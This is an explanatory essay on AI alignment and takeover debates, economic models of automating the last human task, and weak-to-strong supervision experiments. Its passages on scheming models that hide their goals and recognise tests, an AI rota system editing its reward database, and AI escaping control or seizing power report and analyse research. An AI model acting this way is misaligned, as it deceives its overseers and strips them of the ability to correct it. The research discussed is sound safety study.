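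Barak objects that AIs would care about things besides escape, so hidden goals would show in smaller ways first. There would also be many copies from several companies, and some would get caught. Even if a copy gives itself away on only one occasion in a thousand, the chance of this happening at least once in a thousand independent occasions is 63%. But one of his co-authors on a paper about scheming (hiding one's real aims from one's overseers) expected the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests, which would look like progress. Companies would also have commercial reasons to train away the bad behaviour they saw without fixing its cause.

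Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher at Redwood, described a worrying case in the same discussion. Suppose schemers above a certain level of ability can reliably avoid detection, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the less capable schemers, and their methods would have to keep working on more capable ones they had never caught. Greenblatt still thought people could probably study the problem in advance, though he expected this to be difficult and easy to get wrong. Barak's prediction of growing, visible failures can at least be tested, and the incidents of 2026 are some of the first evidence on it.

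### When abilities generalise further than alignment

Soares's "sharp left turn" is a possible explanation of why alignment methods would fail just when they are most needed. On this view, an AI eventually becomes able to apply what it has learned far outside the situations in which it learned it, but its good behaviour doesn't carry over to the new situations.

MIRI's list attributes the difference to feedback. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs about the world because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a goal that merely coincides with the right one in every training case, because that goal causes no errors during training. Yudkowsky also thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core and that alignment does not.

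A hypothetical AI writes the staff rota for a hospital, and its developers reward it when nurses report that they are satisfied. For years, the only way to get good reports is to write good rotas. Then the AI gains access to the database that holds the reports. Its planning ability works just as well for editing reports as for writing rotas. If it learned to pursue good reports rather than satisfied nurses, it will now edit the database, and its behavior in the earlier years would not have shown which goal it had.

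Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever made people leave more descendants, but people never came to pursue that as a goal. For a long time this made little difference, because their desires still led them to reproduce. That remained true even after farming began, which he places about 40,000 years into humanity's 50,000-year rise. Then people developed a great deal of technology in one fast burst, including contraception, and many of the conditions that had kept their desires in line with reproduction disappeared together. He expects AI systems to go wrong in the same way, late and in many respects at once.

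Christiano agrees that an AI learns how the world works more robustly than it learns a habit such as being nice. But he considers natural selection a weak analogy because developers can deliberately shape what they train, and he prefers to compare training with animal breeding. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely be so throughout the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he expects it might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

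*Sharp Left Turn discourse* suggests that the turn could come with a new kind of AI. Today's models can build up new knowledge only within the limited text they can consider at once, or during training that still depends partly on what people already know. A future learning method might remove these limits, possibly when somebody trains a new system from scratch. Christiano's point that developers can keep training as intelligence rises would then be less reassuring, because the new system would not be a slightly better version of the old one.

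Barak doesn't believe that an alignment technique could work one day and completely fail after a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips, as happens in the book's story. He adds that if superintelligence requires a completely different approach, it is probably further away than people think. A critic answered that both the current approach and a different one might lead to superintelligence, and that a breakthrough could come at any time. This is possible, but the sharp left turn then depends on a sudden change in how AI learns, which is part of the dispute about jumps in capability. For anyone who expects smooth progress, the sharp left turn is therefore a weaker argument than the critical try.

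### Years of roughly human-level AI

*The Problem* predicts that once AI can do a task at all, it will very soon do it vastly better than any human. In the comments, critics objected less to the likely end point than to the omission of the years before it. If AIs about as good as people at software engineering, research and computer security exist for several years before far stronger ones arrive, it will be much more obvious by then that AI is a huge deal. Researchers could also study when AIs start to turn against people, and use the weaker AIs to do alignment research or guard stronger ones.

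One critic thought that a three-year window would make takeover about a third as likely. MIRI's side replied that its critics are too confident about what would happen in such a window. The critics' hopes include AIs that help people reason better, breakthroughs in understanding neural networks, and a pause on the brink of superintelligence. If these would tend to fail for the same reasons, a long list of them doesn't add much safety.

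In reply to the dragon analogy, Shlegeris argued that AI is dangerous only if it is able to take over and wants to. The worst case is that both arise at very similar levels of capability, but he saw no strong reason to expect this, since an individual human is clever enough to plot against people but generally not to overpower humanity. If the desire to take over comes much earlier than the ability, researchers can study it in systems that are too weak to succeed. If it comes much later, people will for a time have AIs that are better than them at everything but not hostile, and can ask those AIs for help.

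How likely that is depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the wish and the ability arise independently, each at a random point in a 20-year period. The chance that they arise within a year of each other is about 10%. The chance rises to 36% if the same progress takes 5 years, and to 75% if it takes 2 years. This is one way takeoff speed matters even if capability never jumps.

But Yudkowsky wouldn't accept that the ability to seize power and the attempt to do so are independent. On his view, an AI first seriously considers seizing power when it expects to succeed, so gaining the ability may prompt the attempt. The two would then seem to arrive together, however slowly capability rises. An AI might have goals that conflict with human survival for years without having a reason to act on them. Shlegeris's argument therefore works only if researchers can detect such goals before the AI acts.

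### Whether AI could solve alignment before it could rebel

Many researchers hope to use AI to solve alignment during those years. Joe Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment*, argues that an AI smart enough to do this would also be smart enough to rebel. He starts from Greenblatt's thought experiment, in which AIs surpass the top human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other research that can be done on a computer. The AIs in it also try hard to do what their developer wants, even on tasks that are hard to check.

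Rogero thinks AIs this capable, given their speed and numbers, might already be able to take over the world. He also doubts they would remain ignorant of their own motives. Any set of instructions contains conflicts and ambiguities, and an AI would have to resolve most of them itself, because it would get little done if it asked a human about every one. An AI with better judgement than groups of human experts would probably notice where its own goals differed from its makers', and might then wonder why it should solve alignment for them.

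Shlegeris replied that he doesn't expect misaligned AIs to be unaware that they are misaligned. He thinks people can get useful work out of them anyway. In this approach, called AI control, researchers assume the AI may be working against them, so they try to monitor it and limit what it can do. Rogero suspects that any AI able to solve alignment could also escape such controls.

Greenblatt conceded that the AIs in his thought experiment would pose a serious threat and would often understand their own motives. He also agreed that they could probably take over without getting any smarter if people deployed them widely for several years without strong countermeasures. But he asked why Rogero assumed they would have the wrong goals. Rogero answered that this was part of the premise, because anyone who could build a powerful AI with the right goals wouldn't need it to solve alignment.

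That answer misses the difference between aligning an AI just capable enough to take over safety research and aligning one that is wildly superhuman. Greenblatt thinks the first may be much easier. The two men also meant different things by alignment. Rogero meant an AI that would pursue human values completely, even after reflecting on its goals. Greenblatt asked only for an AI that doesn't scheme, accepts correction, and really tries to do what people want when they leave safety research to it. Rogero makes a strong case that any AI capable of doing the whole job would be dangerous. But Greenblatt's plan already assumes a dangerous AI and relies on making it trustworthy enough to do the work.

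Weaker AIs could still help with that. Greenblatt expects them to multiply the work done on aligning the first AIs that people put in charge of safety research. Christiano expects AI to contribute in small ways, such as suggesting ideas and finding flaws in them, well before it can double the pace of AI research. Once it can, he thinks it should also greatly speed up alignment research. Simon Lermen, a reader of Rogero's, compared this hope to an excavation. If alignment is all sand, enough AI workers with shovels will get through it, but if there is bedrock underneath that only a work of genius could break, extra human-level labour won't help.

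Passing the work from one generation of AI to the next also means there is more than one critical try. A reader of Barak's essay described this as a repeated game that people can lose only once. If each generation has a 95% chance of aligning the next, the chance of getting through ten generations is about 60%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 90%. The odds might improve along the way, since each success provides a better team for the next attempt, or worsen if small errors pass from one generation to the next.

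### Where the break would come

None of these arguments requires AI to be better than people at everything. On MIRI's list, for example, an AI counts as dangerous if it can gain unauthorised access to the internet and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks.

In the ten-skill example, suppose an AI can overpower people once it surpasses the best humans at three particular skills, which it does in years 6, 9 and 13. The critical try could then come in year 13, when people are still better at two skills and the AI is seven years from surpassing them at all ten. If the AI also needs an army of robots, and factories can't supply one until year 25, it would be better than people at every thinking task for five years before it could overpower them.

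| Argument | What changes | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Critical try | An AI could overpower humanity | Before or after full superiority, depending on its equipment and people's defences |
| Sharp left turn | Abilities carry over to new situations better than alignment does | When AI becomes able to generalise far, which could be well before full superiority |
| Rogero's argument | An AI that could solve alignment could also rebel | Probably before, since research doesn't require every skill |
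| Late scheming | AIs start to plot against people | Somewhat after |
| Christiano's breeding analogy | Training no longer keeps AI friendly | Perhaps far after |

The late-scheming row comes from a commenter on *The Problem* who gave about a 60% chance that AIs mostly won't scheme until somewhat after they surpass top human experts at nearly everything. He gave about a 35% chance that this period happens and people use it well enough to hand over alignment work safely.

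All five arguments contradict the idea that AI safety remains the same problem throughout, because each involves a new kind of failure or the loss of the chance to correct one. But they are compatible with the narrower idea that nothing special happens when AI surpasses people at the last remaining skill. Someone could accept Yudkowsky's whole argument and still think that moment is unimportant, perhaps because AI would already have killed everyone by then.

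Several changes might still come so close together that full superiority would roughly coincide with them all. Yudkowsky asked Shlegeris whether he expected a long time to pass between AIs improving themselves, becoming smarter than any individual human, becoming smarter than humanity, and being able to take over. Shlegeris said he didn't expect any of it to happen comfortably. If all four came within a few months, the distinctions in the table would matter less in practice, though full superiority would be a sign of the danger rather than its cause.

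Barak thinks treating takeover as a single event hides too much, because AIs will probably gain dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other fields at different times, and the harm they could do also depends on how far people have built them into the economy. Christiano similarly expects that by the time an AI could decisively overpower people with advanced nanotechnology, other AIs will either have killed them by more ordinary means or have radically advanced human research and development. In the second case, defences would also have improved, so an AI would need to be more capable to overpower humanity.

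Christiano thinks danger grows with the share of thinking that machines do. He compares this to an employer having many bad employees and few good ones. As AI's share of the work rises from 10% to 90%, machines go from doing a ninth as much as people to nine times as much. At 99%, they do 99 times as much. People could therefore lose most of their ability to resist well before AI takes over the last task. Christiano also thinks AI's speed and low cost could transform the world while it is still worse than people in many important ways.

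Danger that builds up gradually can still end in a sudden event. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance. He also expects that it would take less than a year to go from AI being involved only in research and development to AI controlling everything, with killer robots everywhere. During that time, the last few per cent of the work could matter a great deal if it consisted of checking what the machines were doing.

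## Economic models of automating the last human task

Economists who study automation usually model production as a long list of tasks, some of which machines can do and the rest of which require people. They then look at how output and wages change as the number of tasks that still need people falls to zero. Full automation takes more than AI that is smarter than humans in every way, because the tasks include nursing and laying pipes as well as thinking.

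The results depend mainly on how well tasks can substitute for one another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0, the product is only as good as its worst part, as in the last column of the ten-skill table. At 1, every task is still necessary, but enough of the others can make up for a shortage of any one. Above 1, the economy could do without some tasks. Models of automation often assume a value between 0 and 1. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this case "weak link" production, because output depends most on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

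### A worked example

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output behaves like the average speed of a journey in which each task is an equally long stretch of road. A driver who covers half the distance at 1,000 km/h and the other half at 2 km/h averages only about 4 km/h, because nearly all the time is spent on the slow half.

Let machines do a share f of the tasks, each at speed K. The whole workforce counts as one unit of labour and spreads itself evenly over the other tasks, so people do each of those at speed 1/(1 − f). They get faster as their list gets shorter. Output is then:

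Y = 1/(f/K + (1 − f)²)

Extra human labour adds output at a rate of Y²(1 − f)² per unit, which in a competitive market is also the wage. Before any automation, output and the wage are both 1. With machines that work at a speed of 1,000, the figures are:

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Value of extra human labour | Output lost if half the people stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 50% |
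| 90% | 92 | 84 | 48% |
| 97% | 535 | 257 | 32% |
| 99% | 917 | 84 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

Automating the last 1% of tasks raises output by about 9%, and the last 0.1% adds almost nothing, so output doesn't jump at the end. The wage peaks when machines do about 97% of the tasks, then falls nearly back to 1. Up to the peak, the human tasks limit output, so extra help with them is very valuable. After it, so many people work on so few tasks that these tasks hardly slow the economy. When 99.9% of tasks are automated, people get through each remaining task as fast as a machine would.

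At the end of *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo writes that today's economy would collapse if half the workforce stopped working, but that in a fully automated economy nobody would miss them.

If everyone stopped working before machines could do the last task, output would fall to zero, even when the wage has fallen to 1. At 99.9% automation, a thousandth of the workforce would be enough to keep output at half its level. Once machines can do the last task, everyone could leave and the economy would lose only about 0.1% of its output. A small group that can stop all production by walking out has some power over whoever runs the machines, and in this example it keeps that power until the last task is automated. Full automation would end that power, but the loss wouldn't be visible in output or wages.

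### Why better machines make the last task matter more

The smooth ending depends on K staying at 1,000. However fast the machines become, output in this example can't exceed 1/(1 − f)². That limit is 100 when machines do 90% of the tasks and 10,000 when they do 99%, and there is no limit when they do 100%. If K were 1,000,000, automating the last 1% of tasks would raise output from about 9,900 to 1,000,000.

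These limits are very sensitive to the elasticity. With 90% of tasks automated, the limit is about 18 at an elasticity of 0.2 and 1,000 at an elasticity of two-thirds, and there is no limit at an elasticity of 1.

The jump in output also depends on how many tasks the last step automates. If the last 10% of tasks all required the same missing ability, they would be automated together, and output would jump from 92 to 1,000 even with K at 1,000.

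But an economy probably wouldn't stay at 99% automation for long while its machines became a thousand times faster. By then, 99% of all income would be going to human workers, so anyone who could automate their tasks would have an enormous incentive to do it. Christiano's argument about developers who go after easy improvements also applies here. Automating the last task would cause a huge leap only if a huge effort had failed to automate it earlier, or if the law had reserved it for people.

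### Whether growth takes off

In a model by Aghion and colleagues, once machines do all the work of producing goods, output is proportional to the number of machines, so the economy can grow by reinvesting part of what it makes, without any more people. If the machines also keep improving, the growth rate keeps rising.

Automating all of research has a stronger effect. More machines produce more ideas, those ideas raise output, and higher output pays for more machines. If existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier, output in this model becomes infinite in finite time, like the AI's score in the simple growth equation.

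With an elasticity below 1, neither kind of acceleration happens until machines can do every task, because scarce human labour holds growth back. With an elasticity of exactly 1, growth can explode well before that. Korinek and Suh (2024) show in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that automating 60% of production tasks and 60% of research tasks is enough in this case, if existing knowledge neither helps nor hinders research. So whether the last task matters for growth depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for an economy close to full automation.

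Restrepo finds no growth explosion, even though machines in his model end up doing all of science. If computing power, or compute, grows by 20% a year and AI only produces goods, output also grows by 20% a year. If AI does research too, output growth rises to 40%, under one middling assumption about how quickly new ideas get harder to find. It settles at that rate because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. In the other two models, the economy can put its extra output into more machines, which raise output further.

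In *Discussion*, a comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) criticise this assumption from the opposite direction. They think the supply of compute might grow too slowly for Restrepo's end state to arrive soon. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013, although the parallel chips that AI uses kept improving for longer. They also cite an estimate from a study of computer vision that employing people would remain cheaper for decades on many tasks that machines can already do, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. Knowing when AI will become better than people at such tasks therefore does little to predict when it will replace them.

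Restrepo also doubts that growth depends on automating the last human task. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level without limiting growth. He suggests that energy, logistics, science, decision making and national security are bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary. Compute-driven growth requires machines to do all the bottleneck work, but people could keep doing supplementary work, such as running hotels, indefinitely. Thompson and colleagues would redefine artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to automate enough tasks for output to grow without limit.

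Fortune (2026) presented the paper as an argument that most human work won't be automated. Restrepo more cautiously calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work never will be. Either way, the date that matters economically in his model is when the last bottleneck is automated, which could be long before AI can write better comic verse than anyone alive.

Rapid growth could also come long after full superiority. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that becomes vastly better at thinking while people or ordinary machines still do the physical work. If physical tasks are essential, the AI's direct effect on output may be modest, and rapid growth depends on how much it can speed up inventions that improve physical work.

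Some bottlenecks may not involve people. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have improved much less, and thermodynamics limits how much better they can get. Faster computation hasn't noticeably accelerated economic growth. New ideas may also become harder for any mind to find, however clever.

### What happens to wages before and at full automation

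Korinek and Suh use much the same task model as the worked example, but they start with a fixed stock of capital instead of giving every newly automated task its own machine of speed K. As automation advances, the capital spreads over more tasks and people concentrate on fewer, until machines and people are equally scarce. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, this happens when 91% of tasks are automated. People and machines then become interchangeable at the margin and earn the same. Automating the last 9% adds nothing to output, because there are no spare machines to do the work.

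The wage can fall quickly on the way to full automation. In one example, with ten units of capital per unit of labour and an elasticity of 0.2, the wage rises steeply until about 80% of tasks are automated. It then drops by about 85%, starting when machines can do around 83% of tasks.

At the other extreme, Korinek and Suh assume that people build new machines as soon as they become worthwhile. The wage then keeps rising until the last task is automated, when it collapses in a single step. With the figures they use elsewhere in the paper, the wage would be about 1,100 at 99% automation and 0.5 at 100%. They prove that the actual wage lies between these two extremes for a wide range of saving behaviour. Automating the last task might therefore have no noticeable effect on wages or make them collapse at once, depending on how quickly people can build machines.

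Their simulations lie between the extremes and differ in how fast automation proceeds:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks every year, never finishing | Keep rising with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
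| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left for people | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse while there are still tasks that only people can do. Growth eventually reaches 18% a year in the baseline scenario, and it takes off sooner in the aggressive scenario because labour stops being scarce sooner. In these simulations, full automation is therefore a poor marker of when wages collapse or growth takes off.

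In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek describes a race between automation and investment. Automation lowers wages by taking tasks away from people, and investment raises them by making the remaining human tasks scarcer relative to everything else. With the figures he and Suh use, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18% a year, investment can't offset the effect of automation and wages collapse, even if some human tasks always remain.

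This explains a result in Aghion and colleagues' chapter that might otherwise seem contradictory. In one of their simulations, people keep earning about two-thirds of all income as the share of automated tasks approaches 100%. That simulation automates a modest fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never reaches the last one. According to a footnote, Restrepo worked out that if automation is fast enough compared with investment, all income can end up going to capital.

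In Restrepo's own model, whether the change is gradual or sudden depends on whether compute or software is scarce. If the software to do a task exists but compute is scarce, firms automate the task gradually as they get more compute, and wages change without sudden jumps. If compute is plentiful but the software is missing, firms automate the task as soon as someone develops the software. Workers can move to other tasks that use the same skill, but their wage drops suddenly when the last of those tasks is automated. He expects the real transition to mix the two. These drops would happen one skill at a time, so automating the last human skill would be the last of many shocks, and perhaps a small one.

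He also argues that workers as a group can't end up worse off than they were before AGI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI and earn their old wages there. Korinek and Suh's wage collapse is compatible with this because the two results use different starting points. In Korinek and Suh's model, as in the worked example, the wage at full automation is the same as it would be with no automation, but far below the wage in a partly automated economy. In their simulations, the wage falls from about 1.4 at the start to 0.5.

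Thompson and colleagues make essentially this objection. Restrepo compares a world with AGI to one with no automation, whereas today's workers would be giving up an economy in which machines already make their labour more valuable. The zone without AI would also have to compete with the automated economy for land, energy and raw materials. Restrepo admits that his argument fails if such resources are scarce, but he expects AI to help expand their supply.

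### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson uses his compute-centric model of takeoff to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. His central estimate is about three years. He expects AI that is far better than people at nearly all thinking tasks to follow within another year.

The estimate depends first on how much more training effort the second kind of AI needs than the first. Davidson measures this in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were additional hardware. He thinks the second kind could need anywhere from ten to a billion times as much, with the most likely values around ten thousand. Two feedback loops then determine how quickly developers get from the first kind to the second. As AI improves, it attracts more investment, and it does more of the research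 into chips and software. If doubling the efficiency of AI software took four million years of human research time, 100 million AI researchers could do it within a month.

That last figure assumes the AIs can all work at once without waiting for anything. Davidson allows for bottlenecks by using the same kind of equation as the other economists, with an elasticity of about two-thirds. If additional researchers help each other much less than he assumes, or if all the work has to wait for experiments and new chip factories, the explosion weakens or disappears. His model also leaves out a new and much better kind of AI, which is what Yudkowsky's side expects.

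Suppose that in the worked example machines go from 20% to 100% of tasks at an even pace over Davidson's three years, while K stays at 1,000. They reach 90% about four and a half months before full automation, and output rises elevenfold over those last months. The wage peaks roughly six weeks before full automation, and by two weeks before, it has fallen by two-thirds.

Real economies would change more slowly, because Davidson's milestones describe what AI could do, and firms would still need to buy computers and robots and reorganise their work. But the example shows that even if automation advances steadily, most of its economic effects can arrive at nearly the same time.

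### Whether comparative advantage protects wages

Some economists expect people to have good jobs even after AI surpasses them at every task. The economist and blogger Noah Smith argues that this is possible and perhaps even likely. He relies on comparative advantage and expects limits such as the supply of chips to keep the AIs' time scarce.

Comparative advantage ensures that the lawyer from the earlier example has something to sell, but it doesn't determine the price. He takes two hours to write a summary that the AI could write in one, so an hour of his work saves half an hour of the AI's time. Nobody should pay him more than that half hour is worth. He can earn up to $50 an hour if an hour of AI time costs $100, but at most 50 cents if it costs $1.

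In Restrepo's model, this becomes a general rule that once machines do all the bottleneck work, a person's wage can't exceed the value of the compute needed to replace them. Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading their paper, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, as a formal version of the argument that a superintelligence might still trade with people, much as people might trade with ants.

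Restrepo explains that AI can't indefinitely specialise in some bottleneck tasks and leave others to people, although comparative advantage is often taken to mean that it would. AI's part of the work would keep expanding while the human part stayed the same size, so the human part would hold back growth until it was worth automating. This is consistent with trade theory, in which a country much larger than its trading partner may produce both goods and set their relative price.

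Estimates of the computing power of a human brain range from about 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate of 10²¹ for all the world's computers combined, which would be enough to imitate between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If AI needed as much compute as a brain, people would still have done nearly all the work in 2023, even if AI had been better at everything. The world has built many more chips since, and AI may need far less compute than a brain for the same work. Restrepo also quotes a long-run limit of 10⁵⁴ operations per second. With anything close to that much computing power, human work would make up a negligible share of the economy and earn a negligible share of income.

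*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, raises practical objections. AI may work better as well as faster, and few people would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate. Explaining a job to a person may take longer than having the AI do it. The jobs at which people have an advantage may also change too fast for anyone to retrain. A reader replied that AIs would be too expensive for ordinary jobs because they could be working on fusion power or curing diseases.

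High prices resolve the objection about quality only when a poor result is better than none. A slow translator still produces a translation, but a delivery driver who crashes more often than an AI destroys vans and injures people, and the damage can easily exceed the value of the AI's time. Restrepo's equations exclude such cases because in them human work always adds to what the machines do. They therefore don't cover Yampolskiy's useless bottleneck, a person whose work reduces total output.

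Scarce resources are a more serious problem for Smith's argument. A worker needs food, land and energy, and AI may be able to make more valuable use of all three. Smith accepts that AI could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food, but he expects governments to prevent this by taxing AI's owners or limiting its use of resources. The reply points out that this is an argument about politics. Korinek and Suh reach a similarly gloomy conclusion when they add to their model a fixed supply of minerals that earns 10% of income. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, where some human tasks always remain, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines.

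### The cost of reserving tasks for people

Society could also decide that only people may do certain jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If society reserves enough tasks this way, human labour stays scarce and wages can keep rising even after full automation becomes technically possible.

In the model's baseline scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would let automation run freely for about 14 years and then slow it down. The loss of output would be small at first, but eventually the country would be giving up almost 100% of what it could produce.

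People might want to keep the task of checking AI systems' work. In the worked example, suppose that checking makes up 1% of all tasks and the law reserves it for people. The rule reduces output by about 8% when machines have a speed of 1,000, a loss many countries might accept for safety, but by 99% when they have a speed of a million. The pressure to let machines do the checking would then come mostly after they had become better at it than people, and it would keep growing as they improved. A country that kept the rule would also fall further behind one that dropped it.

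## Experiments in which a weaker overseer supervises a stronger system

Supervision is the part of AI safety most likely to change when AI surpasses people at everything, because it depends on someone who can recognise a right answer. Researchers use the term "ground truth" for a trusted answer they can check a system's output against. When a person grades a model's summary of a short article, the article provides the ground truth, but there may be none when a model designs a factory that no engineer fully understands.

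### Losing the answer key

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) gives the difficulty of overseeing systems smarter than ourselves as the first reason why alignment might become hard. Hubinger wrote the original version for his colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He thinks it should not be very difficult to oversee a system less smart than you are, because you can read a transcript of what it did, see what went wrong, change the training and check again. You can't rely on this with a smarter system, because its actions may be too complex for you to follow and their problems too subtle for you to catch.

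In late 2025, Hubinger thought people could still understand what models were doing by reading their output. Help from another model saved a lot of time on some transcripts, but only because the transcripts were so long. He also thought that most models at the time were pretty well aligned. But developers had aligned them while they could still check the models' answers, so their success is weak evidence about what happens when developers can't.

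In *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) find the same problem in the mathematics of training. Standard methods treat the answers experts write or prefer as correct. Once experts can no longer tell which of two answers is better, some of their labels are wrong, and the training procedure cannot distinguish them from the correct ones.

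The harm from graders' mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose graders prefer the worse answer 20% of the time. If their mistakes are random, training still pushes in the right direction, because graders prefer the better answer the other 80% of the time. If the mistakes all come from one flaw that graders never notice, training rewards answers with that flaw every time, and collecting more labels only reinforces it.

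People will lose ground truth at different times for different tasks. Anyone can check a forecast of tomorrow's rain, so people might keep ground truth for tasks like that long after AI surpasses them at every skill. Other answers take decades to prove right or wrong, or concern decisions that nobody can undo, and people could lose ground truth for these years before AI surpasses them at the last skill.

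In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says a good test of oversight needs realistic tasks that people can't judge without help, and also some ground truth to show whether the help worked. Few tasks meet both requirements. Most experimenters therefore use an overseer weaker than themselves and withhold the correct answers from it.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

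In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used small models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on the correct answers to see what it could do with perfect supervision. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the larger model does better than the small model that taught it.

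They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes the formula as:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right, the large model trained on the small model's labels gets 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 90%. The large model has recovered 15 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, a share of 0.5. A share of 0 means that it does no better than the small model, and a share of 1 means that it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers.

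Even if each new model recovers the same share of the gap, it can fall further short of what it could do. If the next model could score 100% when trained on correct answers and again recovers half of the gap, it will score 80%. That is better than its predecessor, but the shortfall has grown from 15 points to 20.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The results varied a lot between tasks:

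| Task | Share of the gap recovered with plain training | Effect of a stronger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | The share rises |
| Chess puzzles | Over 40% for some small gaps, close to zero with the smallest supervisors | The share falls |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | The share stays low |

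The last task matters most for safety, since companies use such predictions to train chatbots, but the method did worst on it. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

Rewarding the strong model for keeping its own answer when it disagreed with a label often improved the results. On the language benchmarks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly worsened results for smaller students, and none of the methods tested worked on every task.

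The main danger is that the student learns to predict what its supervisor would say, including the supervisor's errors. With unlimited data, plain training should produce a perfect imitation, and the share of the performance gap recovered would be 0. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share by 15 percentage points, but the researchers needed the correct answers to identify that moment.

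Later work has found similar limits. In image recognition, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that the recovered share falls steadily as the gap between the weak and strong models widens. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds on the strong model's errors and traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. The weak model has to perform fairly well on new examples, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and the strong model must not train too long on the weak model's labels.

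The best result so far is from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which used AI agents to search for better methods. The supervisor model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. On a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, the best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand recovered 23% of the gap. The agents found a method that recovered 97%, and it also worked on held-out mathematics and programming data.

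Another of the agents' top methods had recovered 78% on the small models, but when Wen and colleagues tried it with Claude Sonnet 4 and the company's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the larger model knew, and don't consider this a fundamental limit. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked to a program that scored them against the correct answers, which wouldn't be possible on a task for which people have no answer key.

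### What small models can show about superhuman ones

An obvious objection to these experiments is that a weak model supervising a stronger one is nothing like a person supervising a superhuman AI. Burns and colleagues themselves point out two differences that may have made their problem easier than the real one.

In these experiments, larger student models copied their weaker supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did, which surprised the researchers. That result may not hold when the supervisors are human. A language model probably learned little in training about how much smaller models go wrong, but it may have learned from human writing exactly which mistakes people make. A superhuman model might therefore easily give the answer a human grader would give.

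The other difference is that the strong models had already been trained on text by people who could do the tasks. The weak labels may only have had to bring out abilities the models had learned from that text. Nobody has written text that shows superhuman performance at everything, so a superhuman model's best knowledge might be harder to bring out.

People would probably also do better than the small models did, because they can do more than supply labels. They can notice when a problem is beyond them, run an experiment, or ask for a simpler design. But these abilities would help little if the superhuman system understood the experiment better than people do.

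Failures in these experiments are more informative than successes. If plain training recovers only a tenth of the gap when the supervisor's errors are hard to copy, it probably won't do much better when they are easy to copy. But a high score may depend on conditions that won't hold later.

Hubinger proposes another way to know the correct answer in advance, which is to build misaligned models on purpose. Because researchers create the fault, they know what a good oversight method should find. He expects the best evidence for future training methods to come from tests like these, because people may not be able to judge the results of the real training run. But the deliberate fault has to resemble faults that arise by accident in more capable systems.

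### Debates before a weaker judge

Scalable oversight covers methods that help a weaker supervisor judge a stronger system's work, usually with the help of other AI. In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that the judge can more easily see through a false argument when an equally capable opponent points out its flaws. Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and replies to the judge's questions.

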